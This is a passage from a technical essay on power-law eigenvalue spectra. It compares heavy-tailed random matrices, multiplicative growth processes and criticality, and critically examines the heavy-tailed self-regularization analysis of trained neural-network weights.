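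The visible tail is also too steep. For a square matrix, the formula for the separated eigenvalue becomes λ = s + 2 + 1/s, with s = S²/M, so close to the edge the eigenvalue is well above s. In the example with 1,000 rows, about 11 eigenvalues exceed 4.5 and about 2 exceed 9. The number falls by a factor of 6.3, whereas a power law with α = 2.5 would reduce it by a factor of only 2.8. Over this range the spectrum looks like a power law with an exponent of about 3.7.

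This probably partly explains why fits to such matrices disagree with the formula. When Martin and Mahoney fitted simulated matrices with 1,000 columns and 2,000 rows, α followed 1 + μ/2 fairly closely for μ below two. Between two and four it deviated substantially, by an amount that depended on the matrix's size and shape, and above four the fits were unreliable. They therefore replace the formula with an empirical line whose slope and intercept must be fitted. In another of their simulations, the histogram was straight over five orders of magnitude at μ = 1, but at μ = 3 it was straight only in a central region and then fell quickly.

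### What an exponent above two rules out

When independent entries produce a power law that persists as the matrix grows, their variance is infinite and the mean eigenvalue diverges, so α is below two. In a critical magnet, α stays above two because each spin has finite variance.

If a family of matrices has a power-law tail with α = 2.3, and the tail keeps the same share of the eigenvalues as the matrices grow, independent entries from one fixed distribution cannot be the cause. The tail must come from something else, such as correlation, a scale shared by whole rows, or columns with unequal variances. An exponent of 1.9 does not rule out independent entries, because independent entries with μ = 1.8 are enough to produce it.

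The boundary is much less clear at the matrix sizes used in practice. Ben Arous and Guionnet note that at exactly μ = 2 the spectrum of a symmetric matrix still converges to the semicircle, although the variance is infinite, but this convergence is very slow. Suppose an entry exceeds u with probability 1/u² for every u above one. By the same counting argument, about 11% of the eigenvalues of a square matrix with 1,000 rows lie outside the bulk, and the share is still about 6% with a million rows. A few matrices of similar size would not be enough to distinguish this slowly shrinking tail from a permanent one.

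A single fitted exponent between two and four therefore does not rule out independent entries. Martin and Mahoney place nearly all the trained layers they fitted in the class with μ between 2 and 4, where the random model produces a power law only because its matrices are finite. They use the model to describe the spectra and do not claim that the weights themselves are heavy-tailed.

### Tests for independent entries

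Randomly shuffling the entries does not remove this tail, because independent entries from one distribution are statistically the same in any order. The same shuffling would remove most of the tail in the magnet and in the Student ensemble.

Removing the largest entries, by contrast, can eliminate the entire tail, even if they are a vanishing share of the matrix. Ben Arous and Guionnet point out that the tail of a Lévy matrix depends on entries about as large as the largest one in a typical row. Setting all entries above a slightly lower level to zero makes the spectrum converge to the semicircle. In a magnet no entry is larger than any other, so there would be no large entries to remove.

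The eigenvectors provide a further test. In the two-by-two example, the top eigenvector has 99.99% of its squared weight on the first coordinate, the column that contains the 100. Physicists call such an eigenvector localized, and they call one that involves a sizeable fraction of the coordinates extended. For large symmetric matrices, Biroli and colleagues calculated that an entry S times the threshold puts a fraction 1 − 1/S² of the squared weight on two coordinates, the entry's row and column. This fraction is 17% for an entry 10% above the threshold, 75% for one at twice the threshold and 99% for one at ten times the threshold.

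The participation ratio measures this. It is defined as 1/Σ_i v_i⁴, where the v_i are the components of an eigenvector of length one, and it gives roughly the number of coordinates that contribute substantially to the eigenvector. With 1,000 coordinates, it is 1 for an eigenvector on a single coordinate, about 333 for a random direction and about 667 for a wave in the magnet. For the market eigenvector of stock returns, it is close to 1,000.

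Martin and Mahoney use the fourth root of this quantity, among other measures, and treat localization as a sign that an eigenvector has more structure. That is reasonable if the alternative is Gaussian noise, but if the noise is heavy-tailed, a localized eigenvector may reflect only one extreme entry.

Filiasi, Livan and colleagues (2012), in *On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions*, applied the test to stock returns, asking whether the huge market eigenvalue could arise by chance from independent, heavy-tailed returns. With such returns, an unusually large total variance comes almost entirely from one eigenvalue, as it does in the real market. But the eigenvector for independent returns is concentrated on one stock, and the corresponding pattern over time is concentrated on one moment. In the real market, the eigenvector extends across stocks and the pattern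 extends across time. Filiasi and colleagues could reproduce this only by assuming that the covariance between stocks was unusually large.

Using both patterns makes the test more specific. Bouchaud and Potters explain that comparing days with one another instead of stocks gives a matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. Each large eigenvalue therefore has one eigenvector over stocks and another over days. The possible causes of a large eigenvalue produce different pairs of patterns in these two eigenvectors.

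| Cause of a large eigenvalue | Eigenvector over stocks | Eigenvector over days |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme return | One stock | One day |
| One turbulent day for all stocks | Extended | One day |
| One stock with a large variance | One stock | Extended |
| A movement common to all stocks | Extended | Extended |

The third row applies to stocks that have not been rescaled to equal variance, and to the example of independent variables with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

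The test works best on the largest eigenvalues. *Level Statistics and Localization Transitions of Lévy Matrices* (2015) reports that a mobility edge in the spectrum of a Lévy matrix separates localized eigenvectors at large eigenvalues from extended ones at small eigenvalues. It also notes that there are fewer results on the eigenvectors than on the spectrum, and that some of the eigenvector results conflict. Real correlation can also produce localized eigenvectors. For example, a group of ten closely related stocks has an eigenvector concentrated on only ten coordinates.

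Extended eigenvectors also do not prove correlation over distance. Burda and colleagues compared Lévy matrices with a second kind of random matrix, whose statistics stay the same under any rotation. After rescaling, the two kinds have the same power-law tail. The second kind's eigenvectors point in random directions, so they are extended, but the coordinates have no positions or neighbours. The entries do depend on one another, because independent heavy-tailed entries would single out particular coordinates.

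Heavy tails can produce a kind of criticality without any correlation. When the average of many independent, heavy-tailed variables is unusually high, one variable usually accounts for the whole excess. Filiasi and colleagues show that the formula for the probability of a given average has the same kind of singularity as a continuous phase transition, exactly at the average's typical value. They conclude that heavy-tailed systems are, in this sense, "poised at a critical point". No correlation length diverges at this point, because the variables are independent.

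## Multiplicative growth and Sornette's catalogue of power-law mechanisms

Random growth is one of the simplest ways to produce the heavy-tailed matrix entries assumed in the previous section. A quantity that repeatedly grows or shrinks by random percentages can settle into a power-law distribution, with a density exponent close to two under common conditions. Sornette collected this and many other mechanisms, and their number is his main reason for distrusting the inference from a power law to criticality. Those who defend that inference usually rely on several exponents that are consistent with one another, which is much better evidence than a single exponent near two.

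### A power law from one quantity

Suppose that at each step a quantity x is multiplied by a random factor a and then receives a small positive addition b:

x_{t+1} = a_t x_t + b.

This is a Kesten process, named after Harry Kesten, who analyzed it in 1973. It could describe an animal population that wardens restock a little each year. If the logarithm of the yearly factor a is normally distributed with mean −0.1 and variance 0.2, the median factor is about 0.90. The population then shrinks in most years but grows in about 41% of them.

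To find the tail, let G(x) be the probability that the population exceeds x once its distribution has settled. For large x the addition b hardly matters, so the population exceeds x after a step if it exceeded x/a before it. Averaging over a gives G(x) = E[G(x/a)]. If G(x) = Cx^(−μ), the right side is Cx^(−μ) E[a^μ], and the two sides agree only if

E[a^μ] = 1.

When ln a is normal with mean m and variance v, E[a^μ] equals e^(mμ + vμ²/2), so the positive solution of E[a^μ] = 1 is μ = −2m/v (Troude and Sornette, 2025, *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes*). Here μ is 1, so the density exponent 1 + μ is exactly 2, even though the model has only one population, with nothing to interact with. As a check, the average factor E[a] is 1, so the mean population rises by b every year and never settles, as expected at a density exponent of 2.

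The addition b is small but essential. Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, explain its role through the logarithm of x, which takes a random walk with an average step of −0.1. Without b, the walk would drift down forever, and after 100 years a typical population would have shrunk by a factor of about 22,000. The addition acts as a floor. The walk keeps drifting back to it and sometimes wanders far above it, and the fraction of time it spends more than a height h above the floor falls as e^(−μh). An exponential distribution of ln x is a power-law distribution of x. Other ways of keeping x away from zero give the same exponent. (Sornette and Cont's approximate formula for μ lacks the factor of 2 and would give 0.5 in this example.)

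The exponent μ depends on the distribution of a. For factors spread evenly between 0.48 and 1.48, Sornette and Cont calculated μ ≈ 1.47. They contrast the Kesten process with a branching process, in which each branch either dies or splits in two. With many branches, these random outcomes average out, so a power law appears only at the critical point where death and splitting are equally likely. In a Kesten process, the percentage fluctuations are as large for big values as for small ones, so no such tuning is necessary. But *Instability and Information* (2015) points out that the power law is visible only if the average of ln a is negative and close to zero. If the average were −1, with the same variance of 0.2, μ would be 10 and large values would almost never occur.

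The spectral exponent α depends on both the density exponent of x and how x enters the data. If many independent copies of x are the variances of independent variables, they are also the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and α is 2. If they are instead the entries of a large table, the formula α = 1 + μ/2 gives 1.5. The same process can also generate volatility. ARCH models, a standard family in econometrics, set tomorrow's variance to a constant plus a multiple of today's squared return, so the variance follows a Kesten process. The heavy-tailed volatility of the Student ensemble could therefore arise this way, and some researchers explain heavy-tailed weights in networks by similar multiplicative noise during training.

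Interactions between quantities can make the tail heavier without any critical point. Troude and Sornette replace the factor a with a random matrix that acts on several quantities at once. A matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, so repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector, but a single multiplication stretches the vector (0, 1) about tenfold. This can happen because the matrix's eigenvectors are far from perpendicular. They show that such bursts can produce power laws even if the eigenvalues of every matrix stay well below one.

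### Why two is a common value

The worked example has μ = 1 because its mean and variance were chosen to give that value. Gabaix's *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999) explains why city sizes should have an exponent near 1 even when no parameters are chosen to produce it. He measures each city by its share of the urban population and assumes that growth rates have the same distribution for cities of every size (Gibrat's law). Because the shares add up to one, the average growth factor of a share must be one, which is the condition E[a^μ] = 1 with μ = 1.

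In Gabaix's simplest example, a city's share either doubles or halves at each step. The average factor is one if the share doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. Suppose there are 1,200 cities of size 1, 600 of size 2 and 300 of size 4. After one step, 400 cities have doubled from size 1 to size 2 and 200 have halved from size 4 to size 2, so there are again 600 of size 2. Each doubling of size halves the number of cities, which is Zipf's law.

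This model also needs a floor, to stop small cities from shrinking away. If no city can fall below a size S_min, Gabaix finds

μ = 1/(1 − S_min/S_mean),

which is 1.11 for a floor at a tenth of the average size and 1.01 for a floor at a hundredth. The density exponent therefore approaches two from above as the floor drops. For the 135 largest American metropolitan areas in 1991, he measured μ = 1.005, though he notes that the regression gives values about 0.05 too low and that the true standard error is about 0.1. Newman's fit for American cities implies a μ of 1.30. Part of the difference may come from the choice of unit, since Gabaix counts Cambridge as part of Boston.

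The cities compete for a fixed total, but no city needs to influence its neighbours in particular. In Gabaix's economic model, people choose where to live in response to independent local events, such as a change in taxes or an earthquake. His argument would apply to other quantities that grow at random rates unrelated to their size and have a fixed average, so we should expect an exponent near two in many systems without a critical point.

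Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, obtain a power law from steady growth that stops at a random time. If a group grows as e^(gt) and has a constant chance ν of stopping per unit of time, it exceeds size x only if it lasts longer than (ln x)/g, which has probability x^(−ν/g). The density exponent is therefore 1 + ν/g. It is two when the growth and stopping rates are equal, for example when a group grows by 3% a year and has a 3% chance of stopping each year.

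Random typing works in much the same way. As word length increases, the number of possible words grows exponentially and the frequency of any one word falls exponentially. Newman's formula gives a density exponent of 1.94 for the word frequencies produced by a typist who hits the space bar a fifth of the time and otherwise presses one of 26 letters at random.

Dividing by a quantity that can come close to zero can produce a power law with an exponent of exactly two. If y is about equally likely to take any value near zero, the probability that 1/|y| exceeds a large x is the probability that |y| is below 1/x, which is proportional to 1/x, so the probability density falls as 1/x². Sornette's *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization* used this to answer a claim about hospital waiting lists. Researchers had found a power law in the relative changes of the lists' lengths and inferred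 that the lists were self-regulating. But a random walk without regulation has the same power law, because relative changes become very large when the list is nearly empty.

Newman demonstrated the effect in a two-dimensional Ising model at a temperature of 2.5J, about 10% above the critical temperature. The relative changes in magnetization had a density exponent of 1.98 ± 0.04. Correlations have a finite range at this temperature, so a power law with an exponent near two can appear away from the critical point, even in the standard model of criticality.

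### Sornette's fourteen mechanisms

Power laws fascinate physicists largely because of universality, the idea that systems with little else in common can share an exponent because of a deep similarity. Sornette notes that many eighteenth- and nineteenth-century scientists had similar hopes for the Gaussian distribution, which they saw as a kind of universal law of nature and society.

A magnet is critical only at one temperature, which an experimenter has to set. The physicist Per Bak and his colleagues introduced the theory of self-organized criticality in 1987 to explain why critical behaviour might nevertheless be common in nature. In their best-known model, grains fall one at a time onto a pile of sand. Added grains steepen the pile when it is shallow, and large slides flatten it when it is too steep, so it stays near the slope at which one more grain can start a slide of almost any size.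 *Mapping Self-Organized Criticality onto Criticality* describes the general principle as feedback, which in the sandpile means that the slope controls how much sand moves and the moving sand changes the slope.

According to Newman's *Complex Systems* (2011), self-organized criticality was once a candidate for the single cause of all power laws, but researchers later accepted several separate mechanisms. Sornette describes many of them in two chapters of his textbook *Critical Phenomena in Natural Sciences*. In his 2007 article, he lists fourteen and says the list is incomplete.

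| Mechanism | How the power law arises |
|---|---|
| Percolation and fragmentation | Random links join sites into clusters, which have all sizes at the point where one cluster first spans the system |
| Directed percolation | Activity, such as an infection, is on the border between spreading and dying out |
| Crackling noise | A slowly increasing force sets off avalanches in a disordered material |
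| Random walks | The time until a walk first returns to its starting point has a density exponent of 3/2 |
| Flashing annihilation | The term that limits a population's growth acts only at random moments |
| Sweeping towards an instability | A slowly changing parameter carries the system towards the point where it becomes unstable |
| Kesten process | Random growth has a floor |
| Random growth with births and deaths | Items appear, grow by random factors and disappear |
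| Preferential attachment | New members join groups in proportion to the groups' sizes |
| Exponential growth seen at random times | Older items have had longer to grow |
| Constrained optimization | A design is optimal under constraints that follow power laws |
| Control algorithms | A controller keeps estimating what to do from past observations |
| On-off intermittency | Quiet periods between bursts have widely varying lengths |
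| Self-organized criticality | Feedback keeps the system at a critical point |

Some entries overlap, as Sornette acknowledges. Preferential attachment, for instance, is a rediscovery of a process that the statistician Udny Yule proposed in the 1920s. Several of the mechanisms involve a critical point, but a critical point does not always imply interaction. Ordinary percolation has one, although its links are independent. Sornette was responding to claims about earthquakes, weather, solar flares and the fossil record when he remarked that the inference to self-organized criticality is often unwarranted. The list supports him because it shows that a power law is too common to establish those claims, though it does not show that any of them is false.

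Sornette also distinguishes power-law relations from power-law distributions. A relation connects two variables, such as a magnet's magnetization and its distance from the critical temperature, while a distribution describes how often different values of one variable occur. Both appear in percolation, where the size of the largest cluster varies as a power of the distance from the threshold, and cluster sizes at the threshold follow a power-law distribution.

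In a magnet, the spectrum follows from the relation between correlation and distance. The spectrum alone is not enough to infer that relation with confidence, because a Kesten process can produce the same distribution without involving distance.

### Sornette's checks

Sornette recommends starting with the survivor plot, which shows the fraction of values above each size and can be drawn by ranking the values, without bins. The density is also needed, because each point on the survivor plot adds up everything beyond it, so a cut-off bends the survivor plot at smaller sizes than it bends the density. For example, a system near a critical point but not at it might have a density of x^(−2) with an exponential cut-off. At a tenth of the cut-off size, the slope of the density gives an exponent of 2.1, but the slope of the survivor plot implies 2.25.

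As a rule of thumb, a power law should hold over at least two to three orders of magnitude on both axes, and departures at either end should have a known cause. The brightness of the New Jersey wood meets this standard easily. The fitted eigenvalues of the simulated magnet and the first hundred stock eigenvalues after the market do not, because both span less than a factor of ten. Matrices often have too few eigenvalues to span a wider range, particularly when α is well above two.

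Data that form a long straight line on a log-log plot may still not follow a power law. In a stretched exponential distribution, the fraction of values above x falls as e^(−(x/d)^c), where d sets the scale and c is below one. As c shrinks and d is adjusted to match, this curve gets arbitrarily close to a power law over any finite range. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 values above 1. A power law with μ = 1 would put about 100 of them above 10 and 10 above 100. A stretched exponential with c = 0.05 can give 87 and 6, differences hardly larger than chance would produce.

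Multiplicative growth can produce either a power law or a stretched exponential. In *Multiplicative processes and power laws*, Sornette shows that a product of a fixed number of random factors often has a stretched-exponential tail. For ten factors with Gaussian tails, the stretched exponential has exponent c = 0.2. The Kesten process produces a power law only if it has a floor and enough time for the distribution to settle.

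As a last check, Sornette asks scientists to test a model's other predictions, and he complains that they too often stop once it reproduces the power law. Random typing gives roughly the right exponent for word frequencies, but it also implies that the number of distinct words grows exponentially with word length, and Newman shows that this is not true of the words in *Moby Dick*. Yule's process predicts an exponent of about 2.5 for the number of species per plant genus, and the measured value is 2.5 ± 0.1. Newman still thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence, because the process ignores extinction.

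Reed and Hughes's mechanism does better. If growth fluctuates randomly before it stops, both the smallest and the largest sizes should follow power laws. Reed and Hughes report this previously unnoticed pattern among the smallest sizes in two datasets, the lowest American incomes and the smallest 500 of 19,399 American places. A model built only to reproduce the upper tail would not be expected to predict it.

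### Dragon kings

Some events are too large to fit the power law that describes the rest. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, calls them dragon kings and attributes them to additional mechanisms that amplify only certain events. For example, the energies of the small cracks that form before a material breaks follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest of them. Bak saw a great earthquake as a small one that did not stop, which would make it inherently unpredictable. But if large events have causes of their own, they may have warning signs.

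In Sornette's financial example, the Nasdaq index falls 10% in a single day about once in 1,000 trading days. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would occur about once in four million years, yet markets have lost 30% or more in crashes many times in recent decades. These crashes do not stand out in the distribution of daily returns, because it ignores the order of the days. They stand out only in the distribution of drawdowns, which are total losses over consecutive falling days.

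Sornette's best-known example, Paris, is statistically less convincing. Paris is several times larger than expected from the sizes of other French cities, and he attributes this to centuries of centralized government. Gabaix also treats capitals as exceptions. But Gabaix's formulas for the ratios between city sizes imply that, even under an exact Zipf's law, the largest city is at least five times the size of the second in one country out of five, so the size of Paris alone is weak evidence that it is an exception.

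Stock returns offer a clearer case. In Bouchaud and Potters's data, the market eigenvalue is about ten times the next one, and their power law for the others has α = 3. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from that law, the largest would be at least ten times the next only about 1% of the time, so they had good reason to exclude the market eigenvalue before fitting the tail.

### When several exponents agree

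Bak's programme and the wider theory of critical phenomena predict much more than one power law. *Crackling Noise* argues that a theory of avalanches should describe all behaviour at large scales, at least statistically, including the average shape of an avalanche as it grows and dies away. The exponents should also be linked. Suppose the density of avalanche sizes S falls as S^(−τ), the density of durations T falls as T^(−β), and the average size of an avalanche grows as T^γ. If avalanches of equal duration have similar sizes, those larger than T^γ are also the ones that last longer than T. The fraction that are larger falls as T^(−γ(τ−1)) and the fraction that last longer falls as T^(−(β−1)), so

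γ = (β − 1)/(τ − 1).

*Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023) calls this a more stringent test of criticality than the power laws themselves. In a model of self-organized critical neurons, *Avalanches in self-organized critical neural networks* (2012) reports τ = 1.5 and β = 1.9, which predict γ = 1.8, and the measured value was 1.8 ± 0.05. *Self-organized criticality in neural networks from activity-based rewiring* (2020) found that avalanches of different durations had the same shape after rescaling. It also found that the range of the power law grew with the size of the network, so only the network's finite size set the upper limit. *Universal Pulse Shape Scaling Function and Exponents* found experimentally that pulses of magnetic noise in a metal also collapse well onto one shape.

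The test can also identify power laws that don't come from criticality. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015) describes a network that is not critical but has size and duration exponents close to 1.5 and 2, as in recordings of neurons. For these exponents, the relation gives a γ of about 2, but the measured value was 1.5. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) reports that the relation holds in its own model and in experiments but fails in models whose power laws have other causes.

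Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because the relation can be derived without assuming a critical point. The derivation requires only power laws and similar sizes among avalanches of equal duration. *On the scaling of avalanche shape and activity power spectrum* (2022) found that the relation also held in some simulated networks away from criticality. The case for criticality is therefore strongest when the exponents satisfy the relation, the avalanches share a common shape, and the power law extends further as the system grows.

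The flat magnet meets a similar standard, because its distance exponent alone predicts three results: the spectral exponent of the covariance matrix, the spectral exponent of single snapshots, and how fast the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance shrinks. Simulations by three separate groups came close to these predictions. A Kesten process could match either spectral exponent with a suitable choice of a, but it would not link that exponent to the other two results.

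## Trained weight matrices: how the exponent came to be read as strong correlation

For the critical magnet, a single known exponent predicts three separate measurements. Martin and Mahoney had no such theory for trained weights. They inferred from a collection of spectra and an analogy with physics that the weights are strongly correlated. The spectra do show that the weights are not independent draws from one thin-tailed distribution, but the claim of correlation at every scale depends on the analogy. Later work used α = 2 as a training target and α to predict model performance, with mixed results.

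### The spectra

Martin and Mahoney began by retraining LeNet5, a 1998 network that recognizes handwritten digits. One layer has a matrix of 2,450 by 500 weights, and therefore 500 eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur law fitted most of them very well, with an edge at about 3.5. A few eigenvalues lay just above the edge, and isolated spikes extended from about 5 to 25. As with the stocks, an analyst could separate signal from noise.

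In AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, the eigenvalues of the first fully connected layer reached about 30, not much further than LeNet5's, but the bulk had no visible edge and decayed gradually into the tail. Power-law fits to AlexNet's three fully connected layers gave α = 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Across 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language models, more than 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6. Martin and Hinrichs report that the same pattern has since held in tens of thousands of layers.

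Exponents were typically close to two in only some of these networks. The hidden layers of the 2014 VGG networks had exponents from 1.95 to 2.32, but the final layers of the ResNet and DenseNet models had ones from 3.3 to 3.6. ResNet won the ImageNet contest in 2015 with a far lower error than AlexNet, whose final layer had an exponent of 3.02. A lower exponent therefore does not always indicate the better network.

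### The argument and its analogy

Martin and Mahoney's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. The spectra of large trained networks do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.
2. The upper tails of these spectra look like power laws, as do those of random matrices with heavy-tailed independent entries.
3. Training should leave strong correlations in the weights, because the weights have to capture correlations in the data.
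4. Physicists often model strongly correlated systems with heavy-tailed distributions, which reproduce much of the systems' large-scale behaviour.
5. One can therefore treat a trained matrix as if its entries were independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, and use the fitted exponent to describe its correlations.

The last step is a modelling choice, as Martin and Mahoney acknowledge. In both the original paper and a shorter version, *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), they write that they "posit" the heavy-tailed distribution and that the weights themselves need not follow one. Martin and Hinrichs add that individual weights almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially.

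Step 4 is the analogy, and the cited physicists support only the inference from strong correlation to non-Gaussian statistics. Sornette warned against the reverse inference, from a power law to a critical state. Bouchaud and Potters, in their work on the largest eigenvalue, use a matrix with heavy-tailed independent entries to represent noise, whereas HT-SR uses one to represent the signal.

The observation about Laplace distributions allows a better argument that needs no physics. The spectrum of a large matrix of independent Laplace entries with equal variance follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. If a trained matrix has Laplace-distributed entries but a very different spectrum, its weights must depend on one another or have different variances in different rows or columns. This is evidence of some kind of structure, but it does not show that the structure lacks a characteristic scale.

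### Phases of training

Regularization is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers often add it deliberately, for example by penalizing large weights. Martin and Mahoney argue that training itself also regularizes a network, and they distinguish five phases of increasing self-regularization, plus a sixth in which the regularization is excessive. They describe each weight matrix as the sum of random noise and a learned signal.

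| Phase | Spectrum | Learned signal |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur, with a sharp edge | Absent or too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues at or just above the edge | Moderate |
| Bulk and spikes | Isolated eigenvalues well above the edge | Strong in a few directions |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Spread over more directions than a few spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge | Strong enough to dominate the noise |
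| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | The network is over-regularized |

The ratio of the noise edge to the largest eigenvalue tracks the phases. It is one for pure noise and about 0.14 for the LeNet5 layer, and it is set to zero when no edge is identifiable. The phases also apply to finished networks. LeNet5 gets only as far as the bulk-and-spikes phase, while AlexNet reaches the heavy-tailed phase.

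They produced all six phases in a small version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Rank collapse required an extreme penalty on large weights, but they produced the other five by changing only the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each weight update. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers went from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images improved.

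This is good evidence that heavier tails and better performance can occur together within one architecture, but weaker evidence that learned correlations cause the tails, because smaller batches also make each update noisier and increase the number of updates per pass through the data. Either change might affect the tail directly.

### Two meanings of correlation

The correlation between two stocks is calculated from many days of returns, but a trained layer provides only one weight matrix, W, with no repeated observations. Martin and Mahoney nevertheless call W-transpose-W, divided by the number of rows in W, a correlation matrix. In most of the layers they fitted, each column of W contains the weights on one unit's inputs, so a large dot product between two columns usually means that the two units respond to similar inputs.

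The spectrum is computed without subtracting the mean from each column or rescaling the columns to equal length, so it also reflects differences in the columns' means and lengths, which are not correlations in the usual sense. Orthogonal columns of unequal length could produce an exponent of two, just as independent variables with unequal variances can.

The units also have no positions. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, produces a network that computes exactly the same function. Within a fully connected layer, no unit is closer to one unit than to another, so correlation cannot fall with distance as it does in a magnet. (Pixels do have positions, as do the weights within a convolutional filter, but most of the early HT-SR evidence comes from fully connected layers deeper in the network.)

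Suppose one trained the same network thousands of times from different random starting weights and averaged the matrices of dot products between columns. Before training, nothing distinguishes one hidden unit in a layer from another, so the average dot product would be the same for every pair of columns. The averaged matrix would resemble the correlation matrix of 100 equally correlated stocks, in which all the eigenvalues but one are equal. It would have no power-law tail, even if every run had one. In a critical magnet, averaging over many snapshots preserves the power law, because the distance between two sites is the same in every snapshot.

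The phrase "correlations at all size scales" can therefore refer only to eigenvalue sizes in these layers. It might mean that a layer contains groups of similar units, some large and some small, like the sectors of the stock market. Such groups would be real structure, but detecting them would require looking at the eigenvectors as well as the exponent.

### Why two became the target

HT-SR's classification of spectra already had a boundary at α = 2, which comes from random matrices whose entries have infinite variance below that value. Trained weights with Laplace distributions have finite variance, so the boundary has no direct meaning for them. The stronger reason for choosing two is empirical, since Martin and Hinrichs report that the best openly available models rarely have layers with α below two.

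They developed SETOL, a "semi-empirical" theory that combines a derivation with measured spectra, to explain this. It starts from the student–teacher model, which physicists developed to study how well a student network can learn to imitate a teacher. In SETOL, the teacher is the trained weight matrix T, and the students are all the matrices S whose spectra have the same general form. The overlap between a student and the teacher is R = SᵀT/N, where N is the number of rows. To get the layer's squared quality, SETOL sums the squared entries of R for each student and averages the sums over all students, giving more weight to students that overlap more with the teacher.

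For large matrices, known results on random-matrix integrals reduce this average to a sum over the eigenvalues in the tail:

Q² = Σ_i G(λ_i).

The function G depends on the assumed form of the spectrum. With further approximations, the formula yields α and α̂ ("alpha-hat"), two measures of quality that HT-SR already used. The second is α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

The derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats each layer separately, so the quality of a network is the product of the qualities of its layers. It uses approximations from the theory of the linear perceptron, a much simpler network. It also assumes that the eigenvectors in the tail contain everything the layer needs to perform well on new data, and that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to one. Martin and Hinrichs tested the last two assumptions and found that they hold best when α is two or slightly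 higher.

The condition on the product does not by itself favour an exponent of two. In a power-law tail that starts at λ₀, the average of ln λ is ln λ₀ + 1/(α − 1). The eigenvalues therefore multiply to one if

λ₀ = e^(−1/(α−1)),

which is 0.37 at α = 2 and 0.61 at α = 3. Any exponent can satisfy the condition if the tail starts in the right place, and the starting point depends on how one scales the matrix. The reported agreement near two is therefore an empirical finding about trained layers. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that SETOL does not require α = 2 for the best quality, and they present the ideal state as a conjecture.

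SETOL also connects the condition on the product to the renormalization group, the method physicists use to calculate exponents at critical points. In a magnet, they average over small groups of neighbouring spins and work out how the system changes when viewed from further away. The corresponding step in SETOL keeps the large eigenvalues and discards the rest, and it involves no distances. The paper cautiously says that α = 2 "resembles in spirit" a universal critical exponent.

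Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, reached the same critical values, but by studying a measure of how many independent directions a set of points occupies. Hadfield treated the rows of a weight matrix as the points and assumed a power-law spectrum. The agreement follows from the mathematics of power laws and would hold for any matrix with such a spectrum, so it does not show that two is special for learning.

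### Exponents below two and overfitting

Martin and Hinrichs interpret an exponent below two as a sign of overfitting, where a layer fits its training data so closely that it performs worse on new data. In the language model Falcon-40b, every layer had an exponent between 2 and 6. In Llama-65b, many layers were above 6 and a few were below 2. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that when some layers learn too little, others compensate by learning too much.

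Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, tested this interpretation on networks that exhibit grokking. Such a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data for a long time before abruptly improving. They trained a small three-layer network on handwritten digits for about ten million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, a collapse they call anti-grokking, while the network still classified the training images perfectly.

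| Layer | α before grokking | α at peak accuracy | α after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The exponents fell throughout training, and both were below two after the collapse, as the theory predicts. The evidence that two is the ideal value is weaker. Prakash and Martin write that the average exponent was about two at peak accuracy, but their measurements average 2.9 at that point, which suggests that the average reached two only after the peak. The first layer's final value of 0.9 is also hard to interpret, because a power law without an upper limit must have an exponent above one.

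In a second experiment, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It also grokked and then collapsed, but α rose above two during the collapse. Prakash and Martin attribute this rise to forgetting and the fall in the first experiment to overfitting. They note that α was difficult to fit because the power law covered the transformer's whole spectrum. But the theory becomes harder to refute if a move in either direction counts as a failure of the network.

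Their main signal of collapse is instead what they call a correlation trap. They shuffle the weights and look for eigenvalues that still lie well above the noise edge. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, so despite the name, such an eigenvalue does not come from that arrangement. It can come from a few very large weights or from a nonzero mean. For example, in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of independent weights with a standard deviation of one and a mean of 0.1, the noise edge is still at 4, but the mean creates an eigenvalue of about 12.

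Both networks developed many traps as they collapsed. In the digit network, a penalty on large weights suppressed the traps and reduced the loss of accuracy. Martin and Hinrichs warn that stray large eigenvalues can push a layer's exponent below two, so the low exponents after the collapse may reflect a few unusual weights as well as excessive correlation.

An earlier paper on anti-grokking, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), proposes adding a term to the training objective that would pull α towards two. Martin and Hinrichs advise against using α this way, because a network can most easily acquire a heavy-tailed spectrum by making its individual weights heavy-tailed. So they accept that α can fall without correlation increasing.

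### Predicting quality from the weights

HT-SR's practical appeal is that it offers a way to judge a model without test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney tried this in 2021 on a large collection of published models. They tested measures based on α alongside simpler measures of weight size, such as the sum of the squared weights and the largest eigenvalue.

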